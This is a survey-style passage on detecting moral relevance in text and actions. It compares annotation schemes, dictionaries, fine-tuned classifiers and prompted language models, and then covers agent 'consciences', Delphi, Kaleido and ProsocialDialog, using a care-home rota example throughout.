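1. Mark every moral foundation that the comment expresses. (The list has six, because it splits fairness into equality and proportionality.)
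2. If there are none, mark "thin morality" if the comment makes a moral judgement without appealing to any foundation, as in "John is a good man."
3. If that doesn't apply either, mark the comment non-moral.
4. Record how confident you are.

Annotators therefore label a text "non-moral" when they find no moral concern in what the writer expressed. *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (2017) reports that coders used the label in much the same way on an earlier set of hurricane tweets, applying it to those with no moral rhetoric.

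Annotators had to look beyond vocabulary. In Trager and colleagues' coding guide, the word "fairly" doesn't make "fairly universal protocol" moral, nor does ending a tweet about eating fries with #Equality make the tweet moral. But a fan who promises to stick with a team whether it wins or loses every game expresses loyalty without using any moral words.

Researchers who reuse the labels often simplify them. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) counts thin morality as the absence of any foundation. A detector trained on labels simplified this way learns not to flag comments like "What he did was absolutely wrong. Unacceptable!", which the guide gives as an example of thin morality.

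Moral comments were also too rare for random sampling, even in subreddits that Trager and colleagues had picked for their moral content, so they scored every comment by its resemblance to a list of moral words and drew half of their sample from the top 5 percent. Annotators still labelled 63 percent of the comments non-moral by majority vote. The share was about 34 percent in a subreddit where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 86 percent in one devoted to nostalgia.

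### Disagreement, and what averaging removes

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) measured agreement between the annotators with the score 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of cases on which two annotators give the same answer. The score is 0 if they agree half the time and 1 if they always agree. For individual moral foundations, scores ran from 0.52 to 0.71 on Twitter and from 0.64 to 0.83 on Reddit. For whether a text had any moral content at all, they were only 0.34 and 0.38, so two annotators agreed on a little over two thirds of the texts.

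People agreed least on whether a text is moral, which is the decision a yes-or-no detector has to make. Part of the reason is that any one foundation is absent from most texts, so people easily agree that it is absent, while a disagreement over any of the five can become a disagreement over whether the text is moral.

Trager and colleagues wanted consistent labels but did not try to eliminate disagreement through training, because they warned that pushing for agreement can suppress real variation in how people read moral language. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), which covers Chinese social media, contains a similar warning. The Reddit annotators did not represent the general public in any case, since they leaned liberal and their families were wealthier than the average American's.

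Most builders still need one label per text, and the rule they use to combine annotators' labels greatly affects how many texts count as moral. In *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) accepted a label if at least half of the annotators gave it, and about 38 percent of their tweets came out non-moral. Skórski and Landowska accepted a moral label if even one annotator gave it, and the precision and error rates they report imply that only about 21 percent of their tweets were non-moral. The two sets of tweets overlap heavily but aren't identical.

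When the aim is to measure noticing, a majority rule can discard the labels of people who noticed. Suppose three people read the care-home notes and only one sees that the line about turning is morally relevant. A majority vote records the notes as non-moral and treats her label as an error. Accepting any single mark would keep her label, but it would also keep everyone's accidental marks and overreadings.

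In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) avoid the choice by predicting which label each of the 23 Twitter annotators would give. They start from BERT, a fairly small language model that researchers often adapt for classification, and add a layer with separate settings for each annotator. In the simplest version, each annotator has three numbers that shift the model toward or away from the labels "virtue", "vice" and "absent". A larger version has several hundred numbers per annotator.

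They report F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a model needs high precision and high recall to score well. Averaged over the foundations, plain BERT scored 62.6 out of 100 at predicting individual annotators' labels, the simple version 66.8 and the larger version 72.8. The gains were greatest for authority and purity, where annotators had agreed less. But when Ren and colleagues averaged the 23 predictions into one label per tweet, the larger version did clearly worse than plain BERT at matching the aggregated labels. A model can therefore match aggregated labels well while predicting individual annotators' labels rather poorly.

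It is less clear how much of this is moral perspective. When Ren and colleagues replaced the three learned numbers with a simple count of how often each annotator used each label, the results were about as good. Much of what the simple version learned may be which annotators flag a lot. An annotator might flag a lot because she notices more or because she has a lower bar for calling something moral. Her labels don't distinguish these explanations, and neither did Reynolds's ratings for his business executives.

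### Word lists, fine-tuned models and prompts

The oldest method is to count words. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, which Frederic Hopp and colleagues published in 2021, lists about 3,200 words, each with a weight between 0 and 1 for each moral foundation. They derived it from news articles in which crowd workers had highlighted moral passages. To score a new text, a program averages the weights of the words it finds in the dictionary.

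Matching text against a list of moral words takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found serious faults in the three most popular lists. Almost 90 percent of the words in one of them, the extended dictionary, appear in neither of the others. One list ties "father" to authority and "mother" to care. In one 140-word post, the word "refuse" was enough for the post to be labelled as being about authority.

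Fine-tuning handles context better. A developer takes a model that has already learned general patterns of language, adds an output for the label, and continues training on the annotated texts. Preniqi and colleagues trained a separate BERT model for each virtue and vice. Most texts lack any given label, so the researchers weighted errors on the rarer class more heavily during training. Averaged over ten labels, their models reached an F1 of 0.45, compared with 0.26 for a word list. GPT-4, which received only written instructions and descriptions of the labels, scored 0.31.

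Nguyen and colleagues trained their Mformer models on 87,135 tweets, Reddit comments and news sentences. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random text with the label than to a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and Mformer reached 0.83 to 0.85 depending on the moral foundation.

Prompting a language model needs no training data. In a typical prompt, the researcher describes the model as an expert in moral psychology and asks it to mark each foundation as true or false for a given text.

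These scores are for particular foundations. Skórski and Landowska tested the simpler question of whether a text has any moral content. They compared prompted models with DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, which they fine-tuned. The table shows their 2025 results in percent, with short prompts for the prompted models.

| Model | Tweets: recall | Tweets: false alarms | Reddit: recall | Reddit: false alarms |
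|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the same source | 82 | 8 | 78 | 23 |
| DeBERTa, trained on a different source | 76 | 19 | 69 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 33 | 82 | 37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71 | 29 | 65 | 24 |
| o4-mini | 70 | 20 | 59 | 20 |

The DeBERTa rows show results at only one of many possible thresholds. At what seems to be a more lenient threshold, the model trained on tweets reached 96 percent recall. It was clearly the best detector on the kind of text it was trained on. Claude Sonnet 4 found slightly more of the moral tweets but wrongly flagged four times as large a share of the non-moral ones.

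F1 scores would not show most of this. About 79 percent of these tweets counted as moral, so a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of about 0.88. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score of the prompted models, at 0.877, so none of them beat that program.

Changing the prompt shifted the language models' balance between misses and false alarms. With longer instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's recall on Reddit rose from 82 to 93 percent, but its false-alarm rate rose from 37 to 63 percent. Rewording a prompt is a much cruder way to adjust this balance than setting a fine-tuned model's threshold.

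### Moving to a new kind of text

A care home's notes don't resemble tweets about an election, so a builder needs to know how well a classifier works on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Trager and colleagues trained one BERT model on Reddit comments and another on tweets, then tested each on both. For care, the Reddit model had an F1 of 0.62 on Reddit comments, compared with 0.43 for the Twitter model. On tweets, the Twitter model scored 0.75 and the Reddit model 0.53. The largest drop was for fairness on tweets, from 0.82 to 0.35, and the Reddit model found only 23 percent of the fairness tweets. Some of that drop comes from the labels, since the Reddit annotators had marked equality and proportionality separately.

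Preniqi and colleagues trained models on tweets and Reddit comments, then tested them on Facebook posts about vaccination. The average F1 fell from 0.45 to 0.22. GPT-4, which had not been fine-tuned, also scored lower on these posts, at 0.25 instead of 0.31. The posts were probably harder to label, and the nine annotators had agreed only modestly about them. But the fine-tuned models' scores fell further, from well above GPT-4's to slightly below.

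As a remedy, Preniqi and colleagues added a second output that predicts which platform a text comes from, and trained the shared part of the model to make that prediction fail. The model then has to rely on features of moral language that the platforms have in common. The change raised the score on the Facebook posts only from 0.22 to 0.24.

*Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026), the newest comparison, covers nine datasets. Fu and Rizoiu fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model on tweets, Reddit comments and news, and also trained it to identify the words that annotators had given as their reasons. The model's F1 was 0.72 on held-out tweets, but 0.54 on debate arguments and 0.46 on everyday rules of thumb. Mformer's F1 fell from 0.77 on tweets to 0.51 on debate arguments and 0.43 on rules of thumb.

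Fu and Rizoiu's model had an AUC of 0.87 on the debate arguments, the same as on tweets. It still ranked texts with a given foundation above texts without it, even though its yes-or-no answers had become less accurate. Some of the loss on new text may therefore come from a badly placed threshold or a different base rate, which a builder could correct for with a few hundred labelled examples of the new material. That explanation fits the rules of thumb less well, because the AUC fell there too, to 0.77.

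Fu and Rizoiu score how well models detect each moral foundation, not how well they separate moral from non-moral text. The prompted models in all these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

### Two studies that seem to contradict each other

Skórski and Landowska reported in July 2025 that language models miss a great deal of moral content, and in August that the models miss far less of it than human annotators do. Both studies use the Twitter and Reddit collections and test Claude Sonnet 4.

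| | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A text has a foundation if | any annotator marked it | it probably does, given how reliable each annotator seems |
| Comparison | DeBERTa, fine-tuned for the task | The average human annotator |
| Main measures | F1 and miss rate | Balanced accuracy and miss rate |
| Claude Sonnet 4's misses, sanctity on Reddit | 70% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4's balanced accuracy, any moral content, tweets | 76% | 75% |
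| The same, Reddit | 73% | 74% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of irrelevant cases that a detector does not flag. The July figures for balanced accuracy follow from that study's error rates.

The sanctity figures differ so much mainly because of the labels. In July, one annotator out of three or more could make a comment a sanctity case, and the model missed it if it sided with the others. For the August study, Skorski and Landowska used a statistical method that estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. Suppose that 10 percent of comments express sanctity, and that each of three annotators catches half of the real cases and wrongly marks 5 percent of the rest. If only one of them marks a comment, the odds that it is a real case are

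(0.1/0.9) × (0.5/0.05) × (0.5/0.95)² ≈ 0.31,

a probability of about 24 percent. If two mark it, the probability is about 85 percent. Most lone marks therefore stop counting as sanctity, and the model's apparent misses go with them. Its false-alarm rate for sanctity hardly changed (6 percent in July, 10 percent in August), which suggests that the model was giving much the same answers in both studies.

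The comparison also differs. A model can do worse than a classifier trained for the task and still do better than a typical person. In the August study, the language models' miss rate averaged 19 percent across the five foundations, compared with 53 percent for the annotators. The false-alarm rates were 16 percent for the models and 10 percent for the annotators. The annotators missed more and raised fewer false alarms because they were more reluctant to mark a foundation.

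The August result warrants caution. Skorski and Landowska entered each language model as one more annotator, so its answers helped determine the labels they scored it against. They also had an expert check a selection of posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had. The expert sided with the models in most cases, but this was one person's opinion of posts chosen because the two sides disagreed. One of the published examples is a Reddit comment asking whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". Claude Sonnet 4 marked it for care, fairness and authority. No annotator had marked it for anything, and it isn't obvious that the annotators were wrong.

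The last two rows of the table matter most for a plain detector. Claude Sonnet 4 scores almost the same in both studies on whether a text has any moral content, and its advantage over people largely disappears. In the August study, the average annotator scored 72 percent on tweets and 75 percent on Reddit, and the other two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, did worse than people on Reddit. All three models did much better than people on news, but Skorski and Landowska call that category unreliable because the annotators had only highlighted moral passages and never marked anything as non-moral.

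### Precision when moral messages are rare

Between about a third and four fifths of the texts in these collections count as moral, depending on the collection and the rule for combining labels. Two studies of everyday life found lower rates. For *Morality in Everyday Life* (2014), Hofmann and colleagues contacted adults at random moments through their phones and asked about the past hour. In about 29 percent of replies, people reported a moral or immoral act they had done, experienced, seen or heard about. For *The Paucity of Morality in Everyday Talk* (2023), Atari and colleagues coded short recordings of people's daily conversations and found moral content in 4.7 percent of them.

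The two figures measure different things. Something moral is more likely to happen in an hour than during a short recording, and Hofmann's participants knew what to look for. But the figures are reasonable high and low estimates for a detector that screens everyday messages.

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 messages with 90 percent recall and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, which is better on balance than any detector in the table above.

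| | 5% morally relevant | 30% morally relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant messages | 500 | 3,000 |
| True flags | 450 | 2,700 |
| False flags | 950 | 700 |
| Precision | 32% | 79% |

Claude Sonnet 4's precision would fall more steeply. It was 75 percent on the Reddit comments, but with the same recall and false-alarm rate it would be about 10 percent if only one message in twenty had moral content.

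The true figure might be somewhat better. Trager and colleagues chose many comments for their similarity to moral vocabulary, so an unusual number of their non-moral comments sound moral. A model should raise fewer false alarms on everyday messages, but measuring how many fewer would require labelling a random sample of the messages the detector will screen.

### Moral language and moral situations

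A detector that matched every label in these collections could still miss the remark in the care-home notes about turning. Trager and colleagues' annotators had to decide whether a writer was communicating a moral attitude, emotion or judgement, but whoever wrote the remark was recording a routine. An annotator following the guide would most likely, and correctly, mark it non-moral, as would a classifier trained on such annotators' labels.

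Suppose the resident's daughter writes to the manager that it is disgraceful to leave her mother lying there all night. Any of the three methods would probably flag her letter. It concerns the same need as the remark in the notes, and her writing doesn't make that need any greater. They would probably also flag a memo thanking loyal staff for their dedication, though nothing in it is relevant to the rota.

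These classifiers detect that something was morally salient to the writer. That is useful for studying political debate, which is what most of their builders want to do. Labelling text for this purpose also takes very little moral judgement. An annotator who thinks loyalty to a football team has no moral importance can still see that a fan is expressing it, because the fan has already judged that it matters. In the care-home notes, no writer has made that judgement, so a classifier has none to detect, and more tweets or better agreement among annotators wouldn't help.

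Prompted language models may be less limited in this way. Fu and Rizoiu's comparison includes a dataset of short vignettes that psychologists wrote to illustrate violations of each foundation. In one, a politician uses federal tax money to build an extension on his home. The sentence contains no moral vocabulary, and nobody in it objects. On these vignettes, Qwen-32B, a prompted model that had done poorly on tweets, reached an F1 of 0.79, while Fu and Rizoiu's own model scored 0.67 and Mformer 0.52. Fu and Rizoiu suggest that their model does worse here because it learned from concrete, opinionated posts, while the vignettes deal with more abstract norms. Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuned models had learned how people talk when something matters to them, while the prompted model could draw on general knowledge of what politicians may do with public money.

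The vignettes are still an easy case, because each describes a single violation with no surrounding text, and the models only had to classify it by foundation. The line about turning, however, appears among pages about laundry and visiting times. A user could ask a language model whether anything in those pages bears on what the home ought to do, but the Twitter and Reddit labels wouldn't help check its answer, because nobody asked the annotators that question.

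## Flagging actions and listing considerations before a choice is made

A program that screens actions has to respond to what somebody is about to do, whether or not anyone has expressed a moral opinion about it. In the care home, it would examine the draft rota, not the daughter's angry letter. Researchers have been building such programs since about 2021 and tried some of the first on games.

### Jiminy Cricket

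In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a scene and types a command such as "open door". For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues marked the morally salient events in the source code of 25 of these games, all by the 1980s company Infocom. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code. They marked an event if at least one of five traditions, including utilitarianism, virtue ethics and law, would treat it as salient. Each mark records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder gets a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1.

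An act is marked as bad if it has a bad aspect, even if something else could outweigh it. The marks therefore record considerations of the kind Ross described, not verdicts. The games' scoring is a poor substitute for these marks, because 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points in expert-written walkthroughs were immoral.

Hendrycks and colleagues used the marks only for evaluation in their main experiment. To steer a game-playing agent (here a program that learns by trial and error which commands earn points), they built a separate "artificial conscience". At each turn, the combined system does the following:

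1. A small language model suggests commands that make sense in the current scene.
2. A second network estimates each command's Q-value, the points the agent can expect to earn in the long run if it gives that command now.
3. The program puts "I" before the command and a full stop after it, and a classifier scores how immoral the resulting sentence is.
4. If the score is above a fixed threshold, the program subtracts 10 from the command's Q-value.
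5. The agent chooses among the commands using the adjusted values.

In symbols, the adjusted value is

*Q*′(*c*, *a*) = *Q*(*c*, *a*) − *γ* · **1**[*f*(*a*) > *τ*],

where *c* is the scene, *a* the action, *f* the immorality score, *τ* the threshold and *γ* the penalty. The bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. A penalty of 10 is so large that it effectively bans the command.

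*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of written scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, utility and everyday moral common sense. The conscience's classifier learned from the common-sense scenarios, each labeled "wrong" or "not wrong".

| Agent | Immorality per run | Share of the remaining score earned |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Conscience with the ETHICS classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
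| Conscience with the students' marks instead | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Immorality is the total seriousness of the agent's harmful acts toward others in one run of up to 100 commands. The classifier reduced it by 39 percent with almost no loss of points. (The paper's text gives 64 percent, which doesn't match its table.) Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, but about half of the reduction came from two, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, where the original agent had been unusually harmful.

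Avoiding immoral acts lowered these agents' scores only slightly, but it may lower better players' scores more. These agents earned less than 4 percent of the available points, while the expert walkthroughs, which finish the games, have an average immorality of 14.12. Winning apparently requires some immoral acts, so a ban on them would eventually limit an agent's progress.

The last row of the table shows that the penalty works well when the flags are right, so most of the remaining harm is due to the classifier. It got only 63.4 percent of a hard set of common-sense questions right, where guessing would get about half. It also receives only the command, without a description of the scene, so it gives "I take the lamp." the same score whether the lamp belongs to the player or to a neighbour. Omissions are even harder to flag. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent could help a victim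 and doesn't. If the agent walks away, the classifier receives something like "I go north.", which doesn't mention the victim.

### MACHIAVELLI and steering by separate attributes

In 2023, Pan and colleagues applied the same idea to MACHIAVELLI, a larger collection of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. Its labels cover ethical violations such as deception, stealing and spying, as well as gaining power and reducing other characters' well-being. Their artificial conscience predicted scores for immorality, power-seeking and harm to well-being, and during training it penalized actions whose scores exceeded a threshold.

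Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested that conscience on ten of the games. They scaled the violation counts so that an agent acting at random has 100. An agent trained only to earn points had 162, and one trained with the conscience had 106. Average points were only slightly lower with the conscience, at 27.7 compared with 29.7.

Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to steer agents without retraining them. They trained a separate classifier for each attribute, which reads the scene together with the proposed action, so it can tell whose lamp the player is taking if the scene says so. Average recall was 89.6 percent. When the agent plays, the program mixes two sets of probabilities for the available actions:

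*π*(*a*) = (1 − *α*) *P*<sub>agent</sub>(*a*) + *α* *P*<sub>attribute</sub>(*a*).

The first set comes from the agent's estimates of points, and the second comes from the classifiers. The designer chooses *α*, the weight on the classifiers.

With equal weights, violations averaged about 100 and points fell to 15.6, so the 2023 conscience achieved a similar overall reduction with a much smaller loss of points. The newer method does better when it targets a particular kind of act. An agent steered away from deception had a deception score of 79, compared with 98 under the 2023 conscience. When the classifiers had full control, the killing score fell to 50, but the agents earned no more points than the random agent.

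In this design, the program can detect deception without treating it as bad. The classifier only labels an action as deceptive, and a switch that the designer sets for each attribute determines whether the agent avoids or seeks such actions. Recognition still depends on human judgement, because people had to decide beforehand that deception was worth detecting.

### What "not wrong" leaves out

The Jiminy Cricket conscience does not separate flagging an action from judging it. It flags an action when its score for the action's wrongness passes a threshold. Such a flag can be very useful for preventing harm, but it is a poor guide to which situations are morally relevant.

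*Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman, 2022) reproduces two ETHICS scenarios, one in which the speaker spends time with a very depressed friend and another in which the speaker sets an alarm clock to wake up on time. Both are correctly labeled "not wrong", but the friend's depression bears on what the speaker ought to do, while the alarm clock normally doesn't matter morally. A classifier trained on these labels learns to give both scenarios a low score. Lowering the threshold would flag more scenarios, but there is no reason to expect the one about the friend to be flagged before the one about the alarm clock.

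An assistant with this kind of detector would also say nothing when the care-home manager needed help. Suppose he considers a shorter waking shift, with a relative turning the resident at bedtime. The plan may well be permissible, so a good verdict classifier would not flag it. But it raises several questions, such as whether the relative can come every night.

### Delphi's verdict on any input

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a language model that takes a short description of a situation and returns a judgement such as "It's wrong" or "It's rude". Its public demonstration had received more than four million queries when the paper was written. Delphi learned from a collection of 1.7 million crowdworker judgements that combines ETHICS with three other datasets. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang,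 Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8 percent of new examples from the collection. GPT-4, which was not trained on these labels, matched 79.5 percent.

Delphi handles small changes of context fairly well. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. But it also labels things that would not normally need a judgement, such as "throwing a ball" (okay), "throwing a metal ball" (dangerous), and "throwing a meatball" (rude). According to the magazine Nautilus, it even responds to a state such as "being adopted" with "It's okay."

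Delphi's answer "It's okay" could mean that throwing a ball raises no moral question, or that it raises one and the answer is favourable. Jiang and colleagues included a wide range of social judgements because they follow psychologists who see no coherent distinction between moral and conventional norms. That is defensible, given how much researchers dispute Turiel's test, but it means that nothing in Delphi's output flags a situation as morally relevant. Delphi does sometimes use words such as "dangerous" and "irresponsible", which suggest what kind of consideration is involved.

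Delphi also relies on someone to notice the morally relevant facts and include them in the query. In the care-home case, it would probably tell the manager that "cutting the cost of the night rota" is okay and that "leaving a resident unturned all night" is wrong. Both phrases describe the same plan, but the first doesn't mention the resident.

### Value Kaleidoscope's two scores

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Kaleido, a model that lists the values, rights and duties that bear on an act. It gives each one a relevance score and a separate valence, which shows whether the value, right or duty supports the act, opposes it, or could do either depending on the context.

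Sorensen and colleagues built the training data from 1.3 million questions that people had typed into the Delphi demonstration, which they filtered down to 31,000 situations. They had GPT-4 write roughly seven values, rights or duties for each situation, 218,000 in all, and give each one a valence and an explanation. Three annotators checked a tenth of the data, and all three approved 91 percent of the entries they checked.

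To teach relevance, the researchers also needed examples of irrelevant values, which they took from GPT-4's lists for other situations. For telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, for example, "honesty" is a positive example and "economic well-being" is a negative one. They trained models of several sizes to generate considerations, score their relevance, give their valence and explain them. The trained system generates 100 candidates, discards those with low relevance, removes near-duplicates and scores the rest.

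The three-billion-parameter model predicts valence much better than relevance. Crowdworkers agreed with 92.0 percent of its valence labels, close to GPT-4's 93.1 percent. For relevance, Sorensen and colleagues asked 18 people about each of 700 considerations and compared the model's score with the share who called the consideration relevant. The correlation was 0.30, so the two share only about 9 percent of their variance. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, did slightly worse, at 0.25.

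Kaleido is thus much better at predicting whether a consideration counts for or against an action than at predicting how relevant people would find it. One reason is its training. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the model actually learns to predict whether GPT-4 would have listed a value for that situation. The low correlation may also exaggerate the weakness. If the 700 considerations all came from GPT-4's lists, most were at least somewhat relevant, and a narrow range of relevance usually lowers a correlation. The relevance score still has some practical value. People preferred the system's lists to GPT-4's in 55.5 percent of comparisons with the relevance filter on, and in 51.9 percent with it off.

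A small example suggests that the scores can vary independently. Sorensen and colleagues gave Kaleido three versions of a situation in which Leticia kisses Marco. Consent was relevant in all three. It could count either way in the plain version, but it counted against the kiss when Marco didn't agree. Health was relevant only when he was sick, and then it counted against the kiss. The example was hand-picked, though the researchers say other variations gave similar results. It fits the weak form of the consideration claim, that one can recognize that something counts before knowing which way.

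The table below shows what Kaleido might output for the night rota. The numbers are invented. Relevance runs from 0 to 1, and valence runs from −1 (opposes the sleeping shift) to +1 (supports it).

| Consideration | Relevance | Valence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to residents | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.72 |
| The night carer's livelihood | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.42 |
| Affordable fees | 0.8 | +0.9 | +0.72 |
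| Residents' undisturbed sleep | 0.6 | +0.7 | +0.42 |

The last column is there because Sorensen and colleagues also show how to turn the list into a verdict. They multiply each consideration's relevance by its valence and add up the results:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *R*(*v* | *a*) × *V*(*v* | *a*).

Here the sum is exactly zero, the same total as for an act with nothing at stake, such as moving a spreadsheet column. A detector that flagged only acts with a strongly negative total would therefore miss the rota, even though the relevance scores show four serious considerations. It would also miss the case of Sartre's student, whose reasons for staying with his mother roughly balance his reasons for leaving. Sorensen and colleagues found that such conflict can help identify disputed scenarios. When Kaleido's verdict was spread more evenly over the possible answers, the scenario was more likely to be one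 that other researchers had classed as ambiguous or controversial.

This version of Kaleido judged about 78 percent of ETHICS scenarios correctly, compared with Delphi's 86 percent, though Delphi had been trained on that kind of data and Kaleido hadn't. A builder who wants only verdicts therefore has little reason to prefer Kaleido. Its advantage is that users can see each consideration and set the weight of any they reject to zero.

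Kaleido would still not supply the fact the manager has missed, which is that one resident needs turning. He would readily accept a general consideration like "duty of care to residents", but he might well think the sleeping shift satisfies it. Kaleido lists values rather than facts, though it can take this fact into account if somebody includes it in the description.

Kaleido would also need more work before it could flag morally relevant situations. GPT-4 wrote considerations for the situations in its training data, so Kaleido learned to tell which values belong with a situation, not whether the situation has any moral relevance. Some of the values it lists aren't especially moral. For "gambling with my boss", it lists personal enjoyment and financial well-being alongside loyalty. A developer could treat an empty list as a sign that a situation has no moral relevance, but would first need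 to test the system on many ordinary requests.

A system built to list considerations might invent some for every side. Sorensen and colleagues tested Kaleido for this with ten clearly bad and ten clearly good acts. It listed no considerations in favour of the bad acts or against the good ones, which is reassuring, but twenty extreme cases are too few to rule the problem out.

### When a conversation calls for caution

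In *ProsocialDialog*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how careful a chatbot should be. They labelled conversations by what the chatbot should do next. "Casual" means the chatbot can carry on as normal, "needs caution" means it should respond carefully to a possible problem, and "needs intervention" means a human should step in, for instance in a medical emergency. These labels come close to flags that trigger more thought.

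The dataset contains 58,000 conversations in which GPT-3 played a speaker who says something problematic and crowdworkers wrote constructive replies. Three annotators labelled the problematic speaker's lines at each stage. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers recorded some of the disagreement with grades such as "possibly needs caution". Their best detector, a version of the Canary model first trained on Delphi's training data, chose the right label 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 72.8 percent for a fine-tuned BERT model.

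Along with its label, Canary generates a rule of thumb, such as "It's wrong to call the emergency services just for fun." People preferred GPT-3's replies with these rules to its replies without them by two or three to one. Unlike a flag alone, a rule gives the chatbot a description of the problem, but usually in the form of a judgment that something is wrong.

Canary also learned when to call for caution largely from earlier judgments. The opening lines came from sources including ETHICS scenarios labelled "wrong" and social media posts labelled as toxic or stereotyping. Kim and colleagues added ordinary conversations as casual examples, but they report that Canary still sometimes treats casual talk as needing caution. It probably has more trouble with a polite, sensible request that hides a harm, such as "Please make the night rota cheaper", which resembles the casual examples much more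 than the problematic ones.

The dataset does include omissions. One opening line is "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone", and all three chatbots that the researchers tried in 2022 condoned it. A classifier can learn to catch this kind of omission because the speaker states it. In a draft rota, the only sign that nobody will turn the resident at two in the morning is a missing name in the column for that hour.

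### Rewording a scenario to flip the verdict

A detector based on verdicts is only as stable as the verdicts. Albrecht and colleagues examined this in 2022 by testing GPT-3 on short common-sense scenarios from ETHICS. Prompting it with worked examples similar to each scenario raised its accuracy to 94.5 percent, slightly above the 93.7 percent they measured for crowdworkers. They then reworded scenarios by hand to make the model fail.

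In one original scenario, the speaker has the flu and decides to visit elderly relatives in a nursing home anyway. GPT-3 correctly labeled this wrong. In the reworded version, the speaker "made sure to spend time" with the relatives "even though" he felt very unwell with the flu, and GPT-3's label switched to "not wrong". All ten people who rated the original called it wrong, and eight out of ten still did after the rewording. The median rating for how much the morally relevant details had changed was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

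GPT-3 accepted pouring hot coffee into a cup but rejected dumping "burning hot coffee" into one. Helpful-sounding phrases led it to accept bad acts, and words such as "explosive" or "nuclear" led it to reject harmless ones. Euphemism has a similar effect on people in Tenbrunsel and Messick's account of ethical fading, although most of the human raters here were not misled.

Not every rewording was a fair test of the model. When "I adopted a cat from the animal shelter" became "I wanted the cat, so I took it", the share of people who found nothing wrong fell from 90 to 20 percent, so the new wording had changed the apparent meaning. The researchers also chose rewordings because the model misjudged them, so the examples show that such failures were easy to produce, but not how often they would occur in ordinary use. Still, more than half of the model's mistakes on the original scenarios were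 ones no human rater had made.

GPT-3 is long out of date, and in a follow-up, *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues report that GPT-4 got most of the reworded scenarios right. It failed on one in which the speaker moves a pen into the area an inch to the right of the bridge of someone's nose, because it didn't infer that the eye is there. That mistake is about anatomy and only indirectly about morality. A system has to know what leads to what before it can notice a harm, as Bebeau says of professionals.

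The flu example also shows why a separate list of features could be more robust than a verdict. Both versions mention the flu, the relatives and the nursing home. A system that first listed these facts and their consequences would note the risk of infection, however kindly the speaker described the visit. It is unclear whether Kaleido would pass such a test, since its relevance scores also depend on wording.

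### Training models to look for moral features

More recently, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to train that intermediate step in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, drawing on the psychological definition of moral sensitivity and on Graff's account of it. They want a model to object to "let's donate a boat for them to go home", said of immigrants, for the same reason it objects to an openly violent remark. They fine-tuned three small models of one to four billion parameters.

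For text with explicit signs of trouble, such as insults or threats, the model learns to find the offending words and remove them. For text where the harm is only implied, it learns a longer procedure:

1. List the actions that the text mentions or implies.
2. Work out their consequences.
3. Connect the consequences to moral foundations, such as care or fairness.
4. Explain whether the text agrees or disagrees with those foundations.
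5. If it disagrees, change the part that causes the problem.

The best evidence for the longer procedure comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave its diagnoses to other language models that had no such training. Those models corrected between 89 and 94 percent of socially biased answers, compared with between 59 and 76 percent when they were given diagnoses from a search for explicit words. The evidence on the fine-tuned models' own corrections is harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, the longer procedure did best on biased answers, but in its table the search for explicit words did better.

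The scores may also be misleading, because an answer counted as corrected if it chose an unbiased option such as "cannot answer". A diagnosis that merely made a model more hesitant would therefore raise its score, even without any understanding of the bias.

The first two steps are close to what the care-home assistant needs. By asking which actions a rota implies and what follows from each, it could notice that an empty column at two in the morning means nobody turns a resident. But the procedure still ends in "agree" or "disagree", and the training examples depend on that verdict. Chen and colleagues gave another language model the correct judgement and the relevant foundations, and the fine-tuned models learned from its explanations of them. An assistant reading the rota, however, would have to find the resident's need without being told that anything was wrong.

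## Testing whether a model finds what matters among irrelevant details

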